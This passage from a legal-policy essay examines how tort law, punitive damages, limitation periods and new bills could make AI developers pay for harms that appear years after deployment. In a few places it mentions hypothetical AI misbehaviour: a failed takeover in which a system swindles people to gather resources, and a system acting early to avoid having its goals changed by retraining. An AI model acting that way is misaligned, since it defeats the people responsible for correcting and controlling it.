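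When the state takes a share, the parties also have a reason to settle. If a jury awards $10 million in punitive damages and the state will take 75%, the plaintiff can expect $2.5 million. She and the defendant would both do better by settling for $5 million before the judgment is final, which would leave the state with nothing. A fund for late victims would lose money in the same way unless a court had to approve such settlements.

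A more serious problem is that a fund filled by Weil's formula would be far too small to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. N is an expected value, so the fund would hold $2 billion against a possible loss of $1 trillion, and could pay each victim only a fifth of a cent for every dollar lost. The right charge for deterring a rare disaster can compensate its victims only if the fund collects similar charges for hundreds of unrelated risks.

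Weil's formula is more workable for smaller and more predictable harms. He designed it for catastrophes, but its logic extends to ordinary late injuries whose victims will be unable to collect damages because the developer has gone out of business. In the code case, suppose a fault injures one patient in the second year and experts expect it to injure about 100 more, at $1 million each. A charge of $100 million, held in a fund, would roughly cover them. If the developer survived and the later patients could also sue it, the fund's payments would have to count towards their awards, or the developer would pay twice for the same injuries.

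### The constitutional limits

The US Supreme Court treats a grossly excessive punitive award as a violation of due process. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), BMW had sold a repainted car as new. The Alabama courts awarded the buyer $4,000 in compensatory damages and $2 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court set the punitive award aside and told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio between the punitive award and the harm, and the penalties the law provides for similar conduct.

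*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages more important. The Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on a $1 million compensatory award, and said few awards much above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1, or 2,000 to 1 if the jury uses expected harm. At 9 to 1, the 100 plaintiffs could receive $90 million in punitive damages, which is 4.5% of the risk the award is meant to reflect.

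*Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is a greater obstacle because the Supreme Court held, five to four, that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer urged the jurors to think of the state's other smokers. The majority reasoned that a defendant has no fair chance to answer the claims of strangers, and that a jury can only guess how many there are and how badly they were hurt. Jurors may still consider those people when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was.

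Almost all of the $2 billion in Weil's example represents danger to people other than the plaintiff. The catastrophe could have killed her too, and the Court allows juries to consider the harm that the defendant's conduct was likely to do to her, but a 0.2% chance is hard to describe as likely. Even if she were certain to die in the catastrophe, a 0.2% chance of losing a life valued at $10 million comes to $20,000, a thousandth of her punitive award.

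Weil accepts that courts have been reluctant to approve high ratios, though he notes that some precedents support them. His main answer is legislation. He argued in the AXRP interview that the due process cases are largely about fair notice, and that a statute announcing the new damages in advance would provide it.

That is a good answer to *Gore*, where the Court stressed that a company should know what penalty its conduct may bring. It is a weaker answer to *Williams*, because a developer that knows the rule may still be unable to contest the claims of people who are not in court. Weil's best reply would be that his formula relies on an estimate of risk, which the developer's own experts could dispute at trial, rather than on the claims of individual strangers. No court has ruled on such a scheme. A legislature could avoid the question by charging developers a fee, since these cases concern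 punitive damages, but that would be a tax rather than a reform of tort law.

State law is also an obstacle, because it generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI system could prove. Weil believes that state courts have the power to drop this requirement, but he does not expect them to. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued years ago that punitive damages should make up for the wrongs for which defendants escape liability, and courts did not adopt their view. Legislatures are not much more promising, because statutes that change tort law almost always make it harder to sue. Weil hopes that future alarm about AI will lead politicians to consider bans or pauses, which would make his plan look moderate by comparison.

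### Trout's objections

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections to the plan. Besides the due process problem, he argues that it would require changing doctrine across all of tort law. Weil concedes that changing the rules on punitive damages for AI alone would be odd. But he expects that a broader change would have little effect in other fields, because regulation has already displaced tort law in many of those where catastrophes are possible.

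Trout also doubts that courts will find many compensable injuries that correlate with uninsurable risks. Besides the clinical trial, Weil gives the example of a failed takeover, in which an AI system swindles people online to build up resources before someone shuts it down. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Weil, the host suggested an engineered germ that sickens a few people but does not spread. The germ is clearly linked to an uninsurable risk, since a slightly better design could have caused a pandemic. The link is less clear for the clinical trial, and the host asked Weil what the trial was a near miss for. Weil answered that much would depend on the system's abilities, since one that could not do things like build a biological weapon might have posed little further danger.

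Trout's later work on insurance gives Weil some support. He writes that reducing catastrophic risks should reduce existential risks to the extent that the two are correlated. But this holds only if the correlation exists, and a jury applying Weil's formula would have to measure it.

Trout objects that juries would improvise their estimates of the risk, which would vary widely from case to case and ignore much of the available information. Weil replies that individual verdicts need not be accurate, because a developer responds to the award it expects, and errors in both directions cancel out if juries have no consistent bias. He adds that regulators must also estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and must do so before anyone has seen the system fail.

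Awards that are too high and too low cancel out only if the developer can pay the largest ones. Suppose a jury is equally likely to award $0.5 billion or $3.5 billion when the right figure is $2 billion. A developer with only $2 billion would pay either $0.5 billion or $2 billion, for an average of $1.25 billion. It would therefore be deterred less than a company that could pay either award in full, which would pay $2 billion on average.

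A fixed formula would reduce the variation. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested one in which punitive damages rise with the number of warning signs in a case, such as the system improving itself. Weil considers the formula arbitrary because it weights every sign equally and treats matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. He would welcome a better formula, which he thinks a legislature could enact.

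Trout's remaining objection is that punitive damages would send developers an indirect and noisy signal, so a developer might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. This seems right for a company that expects to persuade juries that its system was harmless. A skilled expert witness can lower the jury's estimate of N whatever the true risk, but safety research may lower N itself by too little for any jury to notice. Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee before they train a model, based on its estimated risk. He argues that developers would then see more clearly which dangers they need to reduce.

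### Catastrophes without a warning

Weil's plan fails if a catastrophe happens before any smaller injury has led to a lawsuit. He lists this among the limits of liability in general.

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he explains how common warnings would have to be. If a harm costing $10 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, the expected harm is $10 billion. If the most that anyone could insure or pay is $1 trillion, the developer must face at least a 1% chance of a warning case to expect to pay $10 billion. The warning must therefore be at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe.

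Weil chose $1 trillion as a round number and says the real limit is probably lower. He told AXRP that existing insurance policies cover up to about $10 billion. If a developer could pay no more than that, the warning would have to be 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe, which in this example means it would have to be certain.

The most capable systems may give the fewest warnings. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, worried that a system might either behave well or cause great harm without anyone catching it. Weil replied that a capable system might still act early and fail, for example because it expected its developer to change its goals by retraining it. He also argued that developers need only expect some near misses, and that a slightly different system might produce one even if theirs did not. He does not claim to know how often this would happen.

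Fear of punitive damages could also reduce the number of warnings without reducing the danger. A developer might train its model out of the small, visible misconduct that leads to lawsuits without fixing the flaw that could cause a disaster. The weight given to precautions that reduce both risks counters this, provided juries can tell which injuries share a cause with the larger risk.

The plan might still help where warnings are too rare to deter developers fully. If a cheap precaution removes most of the danger, a developer will adopt it even when it would pay for only part of the expected harm. Weil's interviewer on Cognitive Revolution gave the example of Anthropic's classifiers, which block dangerous biological requests. As he recalled, they added a single-digit percentage to computing costs and cut dangerous answers by at least a factor of ten.

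For the risks that remain, Weil would let a regulator ask a court to forbid training or deployment. He mentions a system with a 5% chance of causing human extinction, where even the expected harm is too large for anyone to pay. *Litigating Catastrophe* is more doubtful about tort law than Weil is, and argues that lawsuits can make catastrophic risks worse under some conditions and that the tort system should sometimes remove liabilities instead of adding them.

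A warning is needed more urgently when harm is delayed. If the smaller injury also takes eight years to appear, the developer may no longer exist by the time anyone can bring the lawsuit meant to make it pay before the larger harm occurs.

### Paying people for the risk itself

Another way to make a developer pay early is to let people sue as soon as it exposes them to a danger. Suppose a developer exposes 100 people to a 10% chance of an illness costing $1 million. If it pays each of them $100,000 for the increased risk, it pays $10 million in total, which equals the expected harm. This gives it the right incentive to take care, and it pays while it still has money.

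Each of the ten people who fall ill receives only a tenth of her loss, while the 90 who stay well keep $100,000 each. All 100 could in theory spend the money on insurance against the illness, but an insurer might not sell such a policy, and many people would spend the money on something else.

American courts have been cautious about claims for the risk of future harm. Connecticut's Supreme Court allowed one in *Petriello v. Kalman* (1990), where a surgical error had left a woman with an 8% to 16% risk of a future bowel obstruction. However, she had already suffered a physical injury, so the risk was added to an ordinary claim. People who are still healthy usually have more difficulty.

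*Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987) involved 339 residents of a New Jersey town whose landfill had contaminated their well water. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to compensate them for an increased risk of disease that they could not quantify. But it upheld an award of about $8.2 million for regular medical tests, a remedy called medical monitoring. The residents needed the tests because of what the town had done, so the court treated the cost of the tests as a present loss. It recommended that in future cases the money go into a supervised fund, which would pay for tests as people had them.

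Monitoring may detect an exposed person's disease early enough to treat it, and it costs the developer much less than paying everyone exposed for the risk. It does not compensate those who fall ill anyway, so they need a separate right to sue later.

The US Supreme Court was less receptive in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, had breathed asbestos dust at Grand Central Terminal but had no disease. He sued under a federal statute that protects railway workers, and the Court refused to let him recover a lump sum for medical monitoring. It noted that tens of millions of people might have been exposed to substances that could justify testing, and feared that paying for those tests would leave less money for people who were seriously ill. It did not rule out a more limited remedy.

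The decision does not bind state courts applying their own law, and those courts have disagreed with one another. In *Donovan v. Philip Morris* (2009), Massachusetts smokers with no sign of lung cancer asked the company to pay for chest scans. The state's highest court allowed the claim. It required proof that the defendant's negligence had exposed them to a hazardous substance, that the exposure had caused at least microscopic changes in the body, and that these changes substantially raised the risk of serious disease. An effective test also had to exist, and early detection had to improve the patient's prospects. The ruling only allowed the case to proceed, and a federal jury found for Philip Morris in 2016. New York's highest court rejected a nearly identical claim in *Caronia v. Philip Morris* (2013).

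### The limit on claims in federal court

A person who sues in federal court must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the court can remedy. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) limits when a risk of harm counts as that injury. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The other 6,332 argued that TransUnion might have sent theirs too.

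The Supreme Court held that those 6,332 people could not recover damages. A sufficiently imminent risk can justify an order to prevent the harm, but people can recover money only if the risk has come true or has already caused them some separate harm.

A healthy person cannot recover damages in federal court for a 10% chance of becoming ill. She has a better argument for recovering the cost of medical monitoring, because a present need for tests may count as a separate harm. She could also ask the court to order the developer to run a testing programme rather than pay damages, but either claim could fail.

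*TransUnion* is less of a problem for Weil's plan, because his plaintiffs have already suffered an injury. It also does not bind state courts, which set their own rules on standing. Defendants can move many large class actions from state to federal court, but a federal judge who finds that the plaintiffs lack standing normally sends the case back.

### What monitoring could do in the four cases

The chatbot case is the best candidate for monitoring. The developer's account records identify the people who used the chatbot as children, and a settlement reached when a user is 16 could pay for regular psychiatric assessments until she is 21 or older. A clinician might notice the first symptoms and begin treatment. The assessments would also create a medical record that could later help her prove the cause of her illness.

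The user would struggle to meet the test in *Donovan*. A chatbot is not a hazardous substance in the usual sense, and she would find it hard to show a physical change in her body. She would also need evidence that childhood use raises the risk of this illness and that assessments detect it reliably. The Massachusetts court left open whether some exposures might justify monitoring without any physical change, but it was referring to chemicals and radiation.

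Yearly assessments of former users could be worth their cost if early treatment works. Suppose 100,000 former users have one assessment a year for five years, at $300 per assessment. The programme costs $150 million. If 1% of them would otherwise develop an illness costing $1 million per person, the total loss would be $1 billion, and early treatment would have to prevent at least 15% of it to cover the programme's cost. If the rate of illness were 0.1%, the loss would be $100 million, which is less than the programme costs.

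In the code case, it would make more sense to inspect the device than the patient, because an engineer could find and correct the faulty code before it hurt anyone. But somebody has to suspect the code first, and the patient has no reason to ask for an inspection. In the fertility case, there is no child to examine when the developer settles, but a fund could pay for tests after the birth if the drug's maker kept records of the parents who took it.

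Medical monitoring has no counterpart in the open-weights case, because nobody can yet identify the attacker's future victims. No examination could show that they are in danger, and they have no developing illness that doctors could treat early. Watching for misuse of the published weights or protecting likely targets might prevent the attack, but that would be a public security programme, and no individual could claim its cost as her own medical expense.

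## Obstacles to a claim brought years after deployment

Most people injured by an AI system long after deployment would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit. Even if no settlement or bankruptcy has ended their claims, they must establish that the developer is liable, sue before the deadline and prove that the system caused the injury. The child in the fertility case must also persuade a court that the developer owed her a duty before she existed. To keep the dates comparable, suppose that deployment is on 1 March 2027 in all four cases.

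### What the developer could have foreseen

Negligence depends on what a careful developer would have done at the time, so later discoveries may not count against the developer. If researchers find in 2032 that a 2027 model often made a particular coding error, that does not show the developer was careless in 2027. The finding helps the plaintiff only if it leads her to something the developer already knew, such as an old test result that nobody followed up.

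Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the court describes the danger. Any developer in 2027 would know that models write faulty code, but it might have no way of knowing that its own model would mishandle a timer after eight years of continuous use. The law professor Anat Lior favours the broad description. Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that it should be enough for the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, because developers knowingly sell systems that may pursue unintended goals.

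This would only partly help the patient in the code case, because she must also identify a precaution that a careful developer would have taken. A jury that knows only that models make mistakes can't tell which test the developer failed to run.

Earlier lawsuits may make fault easier to prove. A company that introduces a companion chatbot in 2027 can first read dozens of complaints alleging psychological harm, so it could hardly claim in 2035 that nobody had thought of the risk. That claim would be more plausible from a company that introduced one in 2023.

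In the open-weights case, the developer will blame the attacker. LawAI, a legal research institute, told US senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a congressional panel in October 2026 said liability is harder to establish when several parties have modified an open model. After six years, a copy of the weights may have passed between many parties.

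### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, someone harmed years after deployment would not have to prove what good practice was in 2027. But the American Law Institute's current test for imposing it on abnormally dangerous activities still requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. The activity must also be uncommon. Because the test requires a risk of physical harm, a psychiatric illness without physical injury would probably not qualify.

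Product liability is the more promising route, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on whether it covers chatbots. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself in 2024. A Florida court let her claims go forward in 2025. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product where a claim rests on its design rather than on the ideas expressed in its conversations. The court also let Garcia proceed against Google, which she accused of supplying a component.

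A trial court issued the ruling under one state's law, before hearing any evidence. The parties settled in January 2026, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. The National Law Review notes that it does not bind courts elsewhere.

The user in the chatbot case could rely on *Garcia* if she blames a design choice, such as the lack of an age check, but less easily if she blames what the chatbot told her. The patient in the code case was hurt by the model's output, which a developer might call expression. Code that controls a machine has little in common with conversation, but *Garcia* did not have to decide whether such code is expression.

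Product liability also depends more on foresight than its name suggests. In 1998, the American Law Institute recommended that courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, a test that the policy writer Dean Ball describes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, as closer to negligence than to strict liability. Truly strict liability still applies to manufacturing defects, where one item departs from the maker's design. Every copy of a model is identical, so most plaintiffs will have to challenge the design.

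### Warnings and repairs after deployment

A discovery made years after deployment matters more if the developer still owes duties at that point. The communication scholar Martin Hilbert thinks the developer should still owe them. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he treats monitoring a system after deployment and responding to problems as a separate layer of responsibility.

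Many US courts recognise a duty to warn after a sale. Under the American Law Institute's version, a seller must warn if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify the people in danger and reach them with a warning they could act on, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. Courts rarely require a seller to recall or repair a product unless a regulator has ordered it to.

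The duty to warn fits the chatbot case well because the developer has its users' addresses. In the code case, the developer could not find the patient, but it could email the companies that had used the model to write software. The device maker could then correct the code before 2035. A developer that discovered the error in 2032 and told nobody would have committed a new wrong, at a time when it knew of the danger. Warning everyone who had downloaded a set of weights would achieve much less, because the future attacker would not want to fix his copy.

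Even where a duty to warn fits the claim, the plaintiff must show that a warning would have prevented her injury. Federal law may also displace the state's duty altogether, which is the issue in the weedkiller case *Monsanto v. Durnell*.

### Bills that would help people who never used the system

The Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. But US courts have few precedents on who must pay when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) causes damage, Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Gabriel Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that there might be nobody to hold liable.

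Like the Tumbler Ridge victims, the plaintiff in *St. Clair v. X.AI* is a third party already suing without new legislation. She says that other people used a chatbot to turn photographs of her into sexual images. Stone (2026) notes in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* that she has sued only the tool's maker, not the people who typed the prompts.

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, introduced by Senators Durbin and Hawley in September 2025, would do more for people harmed long after deployment than any other pending federal bill. Developers would owe damages for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system no matter how careful they had been, even to people who had no contract with them. The bill counts mental anguish as harm, which helps in the chatbot case. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would apply to every suit filed after enactment,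 regardless of when the harm or conduct occurred, so a statute passed in 2029 could cover a model deployed in 2027.

If the developer is insolvent, the claimant could recover from the "deployer", meaning whoever used or operated the system. In the code case, that would be the device maker. In the open-weights case, it might be the attacker, who is unlikely to have any money. The rule would not help the chatbot user if the same company developed and operated the chatbot.

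The bill also protects a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. People routinely strip the safeguards from published models, so a developer would struggle to argue that it had not anticipated this. The victim would still have to prove that the model was defective when it was published.

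Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, differ on developer liability. One would make developers strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from published weights, but only for five years, so it would not cover an attack in the sixth year. The other, a product liability bill, treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably.

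Representative Lori Trahan published the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026. It concentrates on harm done by AI agents. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. That is the right group to help, since the patient and the attack's victims are both third parties. But the fertility case may involve no agent, only a model that suggested a molecule to a chemist. In the open-weights case, the attacker would have built the agent, so a court would have to decide whether the agent still counted as the developer's.

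The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, covers only hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The bill could matter in the open-weights case if the attack is a cyberattack. The main federal hacking statute is less useful there because it generally requires intentional conduct. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes such conduct as hard to attribute to a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

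New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would make chatbot providers liable for any injury to a user, regardless of how careful the provider was or any contract between them. The bill was before an Assembly committee in late October 2026. The National Law Review points out that the bill doesn't settle whether the user must prove a defect. Of the four victims, only the chatbot user could benefit, because the other three never used the system.

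### The case against wider liability

Ball set out the opposing view in 2025, arguing that American innovation has flourished where the law limits liability, as it does for rocket launches and, in practice, for most software. He compares tort awards to a casino in which a few plaintiffs win large sums, and he expects courts to loosen any new standard over time as they extend it. He would rather let developers and customers divide foreseeable risks by contract, and shield developers that take part from tort claims. He also considers a safe harbour for companies that follow industry best practice.

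A reader of Ball's newsletter replied that contracts cannot settle what a careless developer owes a stranger. If the stranger cannot sue, she bears the loss, even though the developer could have prevented it more easily. Ball's proposal allows contract terms that compensate third parties, but companies negotiating in 2027 would have little reason to be generous to a patient who will be hurt in 2035, and she could not object.

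Opponents of liability for delayed harms also argue that if no one could have discovered a danger in 2027, liability for it cannot have made the developer more careful that year. They say it would only raise the price of the product or of the developer's insurance. This is right about dangers that nobody could have found, but how much a developer finds depends on how hard it looks. If ignorance were a complete defence, a developer could save money by running fewer long-term studies.

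The RISE Act of 2025, a bill in the US Senate, would protect developers from claims over errors that arise when learned professionals, such as doctors, use AI in their work. It would still allow claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

### Deadlines in the code case

A statute of limitations usually gives an injured person two or three years to sue. Under the simplest statutes, the period starts on the day of the injury. Under a discovery rule, it starts when she learns, or should have learned, of the injury and its likely cause. A statute of repose runs from an act of the defendant, such as a sale, so it can expire before anyone is hurt.

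Suppose the developer puts its model on the market on 1 March 2027 and the model writes the faulty code the same day. The device maker sells the patient's device on 1 September 2027. The fault injures her on 1 March 2035, but investigators do not trace it to the code, and the code to the model, until 1 June 2037.

| Rule | Last day to sue the developer | Last day to sue the device maker |
|---|---|---|
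| Two years from injury | 1 March 2037 | 1 March 2037 |
| Two years from discovery | 1 June 2039 | 1 June 2039 |
| Ten-year repose, from each company's sale | 1 March 2037 | 1 September 2037 |
| AI LEAD Act, four years from discovery | 1 June 2041 | 1 June 2041 |

A state with a discovery rule and a ten-year statute of repose would apply whichever deadline came first. On the day the patient learned the truth, she would be three months too late to sue the developer but have three months left to sue the device maker. If the device went through the strictest form of federal approval, federal law may block many state-law claims against its maker, and she might have nobody to sue.

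The outcome would depend heavily on where the claimant lived. Georgia and Indiana have ten-year statutes of repose for products and Texas has a fifteen-year one, while California and New York have no general one. Courts would also have to decide when a company "sells" a model that customers only use over the internet.

The discovery rule may give claimants less time than the table suggests. The patient knew in 2035 that her device had failed, and a court might hold that the failure should have prompted her to investigate, in which case her two years ended in March 2037. The AI LEAD Act would start its four years only when she discovered, or with reasonable care should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. It would also suspend the period for claimants under 18 and for people whose mental illness prevents them from understanding their rights, which could help the chatbot user.

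The same ten-year repose period would leave the chatbot user about two years to sue if she fell ill in 2035, and the victims of an attack in 2033 about four. It would be harsher on the child in the fertility case, because her injury might not become apparent until she was at school. Georgia's ten-year limit does not apply to negligence claims over products that cause disease or birth defects, and it does not relieve manufacturers of their duty to warn of dangers they learn about.

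Legislatures can also reopen old claims. New York used to start the limitations period at exposure, which barred many claims over DES, a drug that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer or reproductive abnormalities years later, after the deadline had passed. In 1986, the state adopted a discovery rule for harmful substances and gave people with expired DES claims one year to sue. The state's highest court upheld that window in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). Someone harmed years after an AI system's deployment can hope for similar help, but only if enough others are harmed to attract a legislature's attention.

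### The European Union's directive

The EU's product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, expressly covers software and includes rules for late claims. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person must show that the product lacked the safety people may reasonably expect and that this caused her damage, but she does not have to prove carelessness or have a contract. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which would cover the illness in the chatbot case.

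A claimant has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. Her right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product reached the market, unless she has already started proceedings. The limit is 25 years if she could not sue within ten because a personal injury was slow to emerge.

The extension helps in the chatbot case. A user who was 13 in 2027 and fell ill only in 2040 could still sue if medical evidence showed that the illness had developed slowly. It may not help the patient in the code case, because her injury was immediate even though the defect lay hidden for eight years. If the 25-year limit covers only injuries that develop slowly, her claim against the developer expired on 1 March 2037, the same day as under an American ten-year statute of repose.

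A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, becomes its manufacturer. If a developer heavily upgrades its own chatbot every year, the new periods could extend the time for claims. In the open-weights case, the attacker may become the manufacturer of his own modified copy, while the developer argues that its original was not defective. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside a commercial activity, although a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers might not qualify.

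Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product reached the market or while it was under the manufacturer's control. This is harder to establish than reasonable care, because the test is whether the defect was scientifically discoverable, not what a typical company knew. A manufacturer is also liable if it fails to supply a safety update that was within its control. A developer that released a chatbot in 2027 and still runs it in 2032 therefore cannot rely only on the scientific knowledge available in 2027.

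Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. National laws may differ on the development-risk defence, because the directive lets states keep existing exceptions to it. Finland and Luxembourg have long excluded the defence entirely, and Spain excludes it for medicines. In Spain, the maker of the fertility drug could be liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered, while the developer of the model that designed the drug might still have the defence.

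Systems marketed on or before 9 December 2026 remain under the 1985 directive, which also ends claims after ten years but has no extension for injuries that are slow to appear. Many children who use chatbots now will therefore be able to claim only under the older rules, unless a later modification brings the system they used under the new ones.

### Proving the cause with old evidence

To connect a model to an injury, a plaintiff needs to know which version was involved, what it produced and how that output led to the injury. Developers delete logs and retire models, and a retired model is hard to test even if its weights survive. Its answers depended partly on instructions and filters that the developer changed over time, and the same question may have produced different answers on different days.

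US companies must preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but this duty rarely helps people whose injuries nobody expects. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep documents about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. No one is likely to make a similar request about a 13-year-old who seems well.

New Jersey's A5607 would make this problem worse for the people it is meant to help. It would generally bar chatbot providers from keeping chat logs for more than two years, unless another law required it or they needed the logs to comply with the bill. The chatbot user's conversations from age 13 would normally be gone by the time she was 15, six years before her illness. Her account records might still show that she had used the chatbot, but not what it had told her. The cap protects children's privacy,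 which is a good reason for it. The bill would also let users download their logs, so a cautious parent could keep a copy.

Courts can sometimes infer a defect without this evidence. Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The AI LEAD Act would allow a similar inference when an incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. A medical device that stops working might meet that test, but the inference would be that the device was defective, not that the model was. The device maker's engineers might have introduced the error themselves or missed it in testing.

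A psychiatric illness is harder still, because it has many possible causes. Suppose that 1% of young people develop the illness anyway, and that 1.5% of those who used the chatbot as children do. Among 100,000 former users, 1,500 fall ill, and the chatbot caused 500 of those illnesses. If nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that it caused any one user's illness is

(1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5 = 33%

A civil plaintiff must usually show that her account is more than 50% likely to be true. On these figures, all 1,500 would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for 500 illnesses. Statistics alone could prove the claim only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk. Some courts therefore look for a doubling, although a plaintiff can strengthen a weaker case with evidence about herself, such as logs that show her first symptoms.

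The EU directive makes proof easier. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. But a company cannot disclose a log that it lawfully deleted years earlier, and the user above would struggle to show that a 33% chance was "likely".

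### Dividing the loss by market share

A plaintiff may be able to prove that an AI model caused her injury without knowing whose model it was. Many women whose mothers had taken the drug DES faced this problem when they fell ill years later. Around 200 companies had made the drug, and the women could not find out which one had supplied their mothers.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let daughters of women who had taken the drug DES during pregnancy sue companies that together made a substantial share of the DES their mothers might have taken. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court went further. It used national market shares and held companies that had sold DES for use in pregnancy liable even if they could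 prove that a particular plaintiff's mother had not taken their product.

Lior thinks this approach suits AI harms that appear only after years, such as those from gene editing with AI. A few large companies dominate the industry, and she considers their models similar enough to justify the approach. Suppose the patient in the code case lost $1 million, and four developers had 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market for coding models in 2027. They would owe the patient $400,000, $300,000, $200,000 and $100,000. If the second developer had gone bankrupt by 2037, the patient would collect $700,000, because under the New York rule the others would not have to cover its share.

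Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use market shares to divide liability outside the DES cases, largely because other products were not interchangeable. DES makers sold the same compound, so a company with 20% of the market had probably caused about 20% of the harm. Coding models differ from one another, so one with 10% of the market might have produced most of the dangerous timer errors. Its developer would then pay far too little, and more careful competitors would pay too much. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a court would need market shares for the right period, and models with published weights may have no sales to count.

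The code case has a further difficulty, since a human programmer might have written the faulty lines. In the DES cases, some company's DES certainly caused the harm. If the device maker can't say whether a person or a model wrote the code, dividing the loss among AI developers assumes that a model wrote it, which the patient has to prove. Market shares would not help the chatbot user either, because she already knows which company ran the chatbot and has to show that the chatbot made her ill.

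Lior also expects the doctrine to encourage companies to document and track the systems they sell. This would be true under *Sindell*, where a developer with good records could avoid liability by proving that its model had not written the code. Under *Hymowitz*, such proof would not protect the developer, so it would gain little by keeping the records.

### A child conceived after the mistake

The child in the fertility case may overcome all these obstacles and still lose, because she did not exist when the developer made its mistake. *Enright v. Eli Lilly* (1991) is the closest precedent against her. Karen Enright's grandmother took DES while pregnant in 1959. Karen's mother was born with an abnormal reproductive system, and the family blamed this for Karen's premature birth in 1981 and her cerebral palsy.

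New York's highest court rejected Karen's claim against the makers of DES. The judges feared that the drug's effects could continue for generations and limited liability to people who had taken it or whose mothers had taken it while pregnant with them. They also worried that broader liability would discourage companies from developing useful medicines.

Under that rule, the outcome of the fertility case would depend on when the drug caused the damage, even though the developer's mistake would be the same either way. If the drug remained in the mother's body and harmed the embryo, the child could sue as someone exposed to it in the womb. If it damaged the egg before conception, the child would be in Karen Enright's position and would probably lose.

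Other courts have been more willing to hear such claims. In *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977), a hospital had given a 13-year-old girl the wrong type of blood. About eight years later, she became pregnant, and her daughter was born with injuries that the family traced to the transfusion. The Supreme Court of Illinois let the daughter sue because the hospital could have foreseen that a girl might one day have children. The maker of a fertility drug could hardly deny foreseeing children, since the drug is meant to produce them. The developer of a general-purpose model is further removed, but it could also foresee that future children might be affected if it offered the model for drug design.

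A deeper difficulty is what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Without the drug that injured a child, her parents might never have conceived, or might have conceived a different child a month later. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the drug made her worse off, because her alternative was not to exist. Most US states reject "wrongful life" claims, in which a child argues that she should not have been born, partly because courts cannot put a value on non-existence.

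Her lawyer would therefore compare her life with the one she would have had if the drug had contained no error. This works if she would still have been born, and healthy, with the corrected drug. But if correcting the formula would have changed which egg was fertilised, she would never have been born. Her parents could still claim the cost of her care without having to show that she would have been better off unborn, but their own deadline might expire while she was a child.

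## Insurance and funds that can still pay decades later

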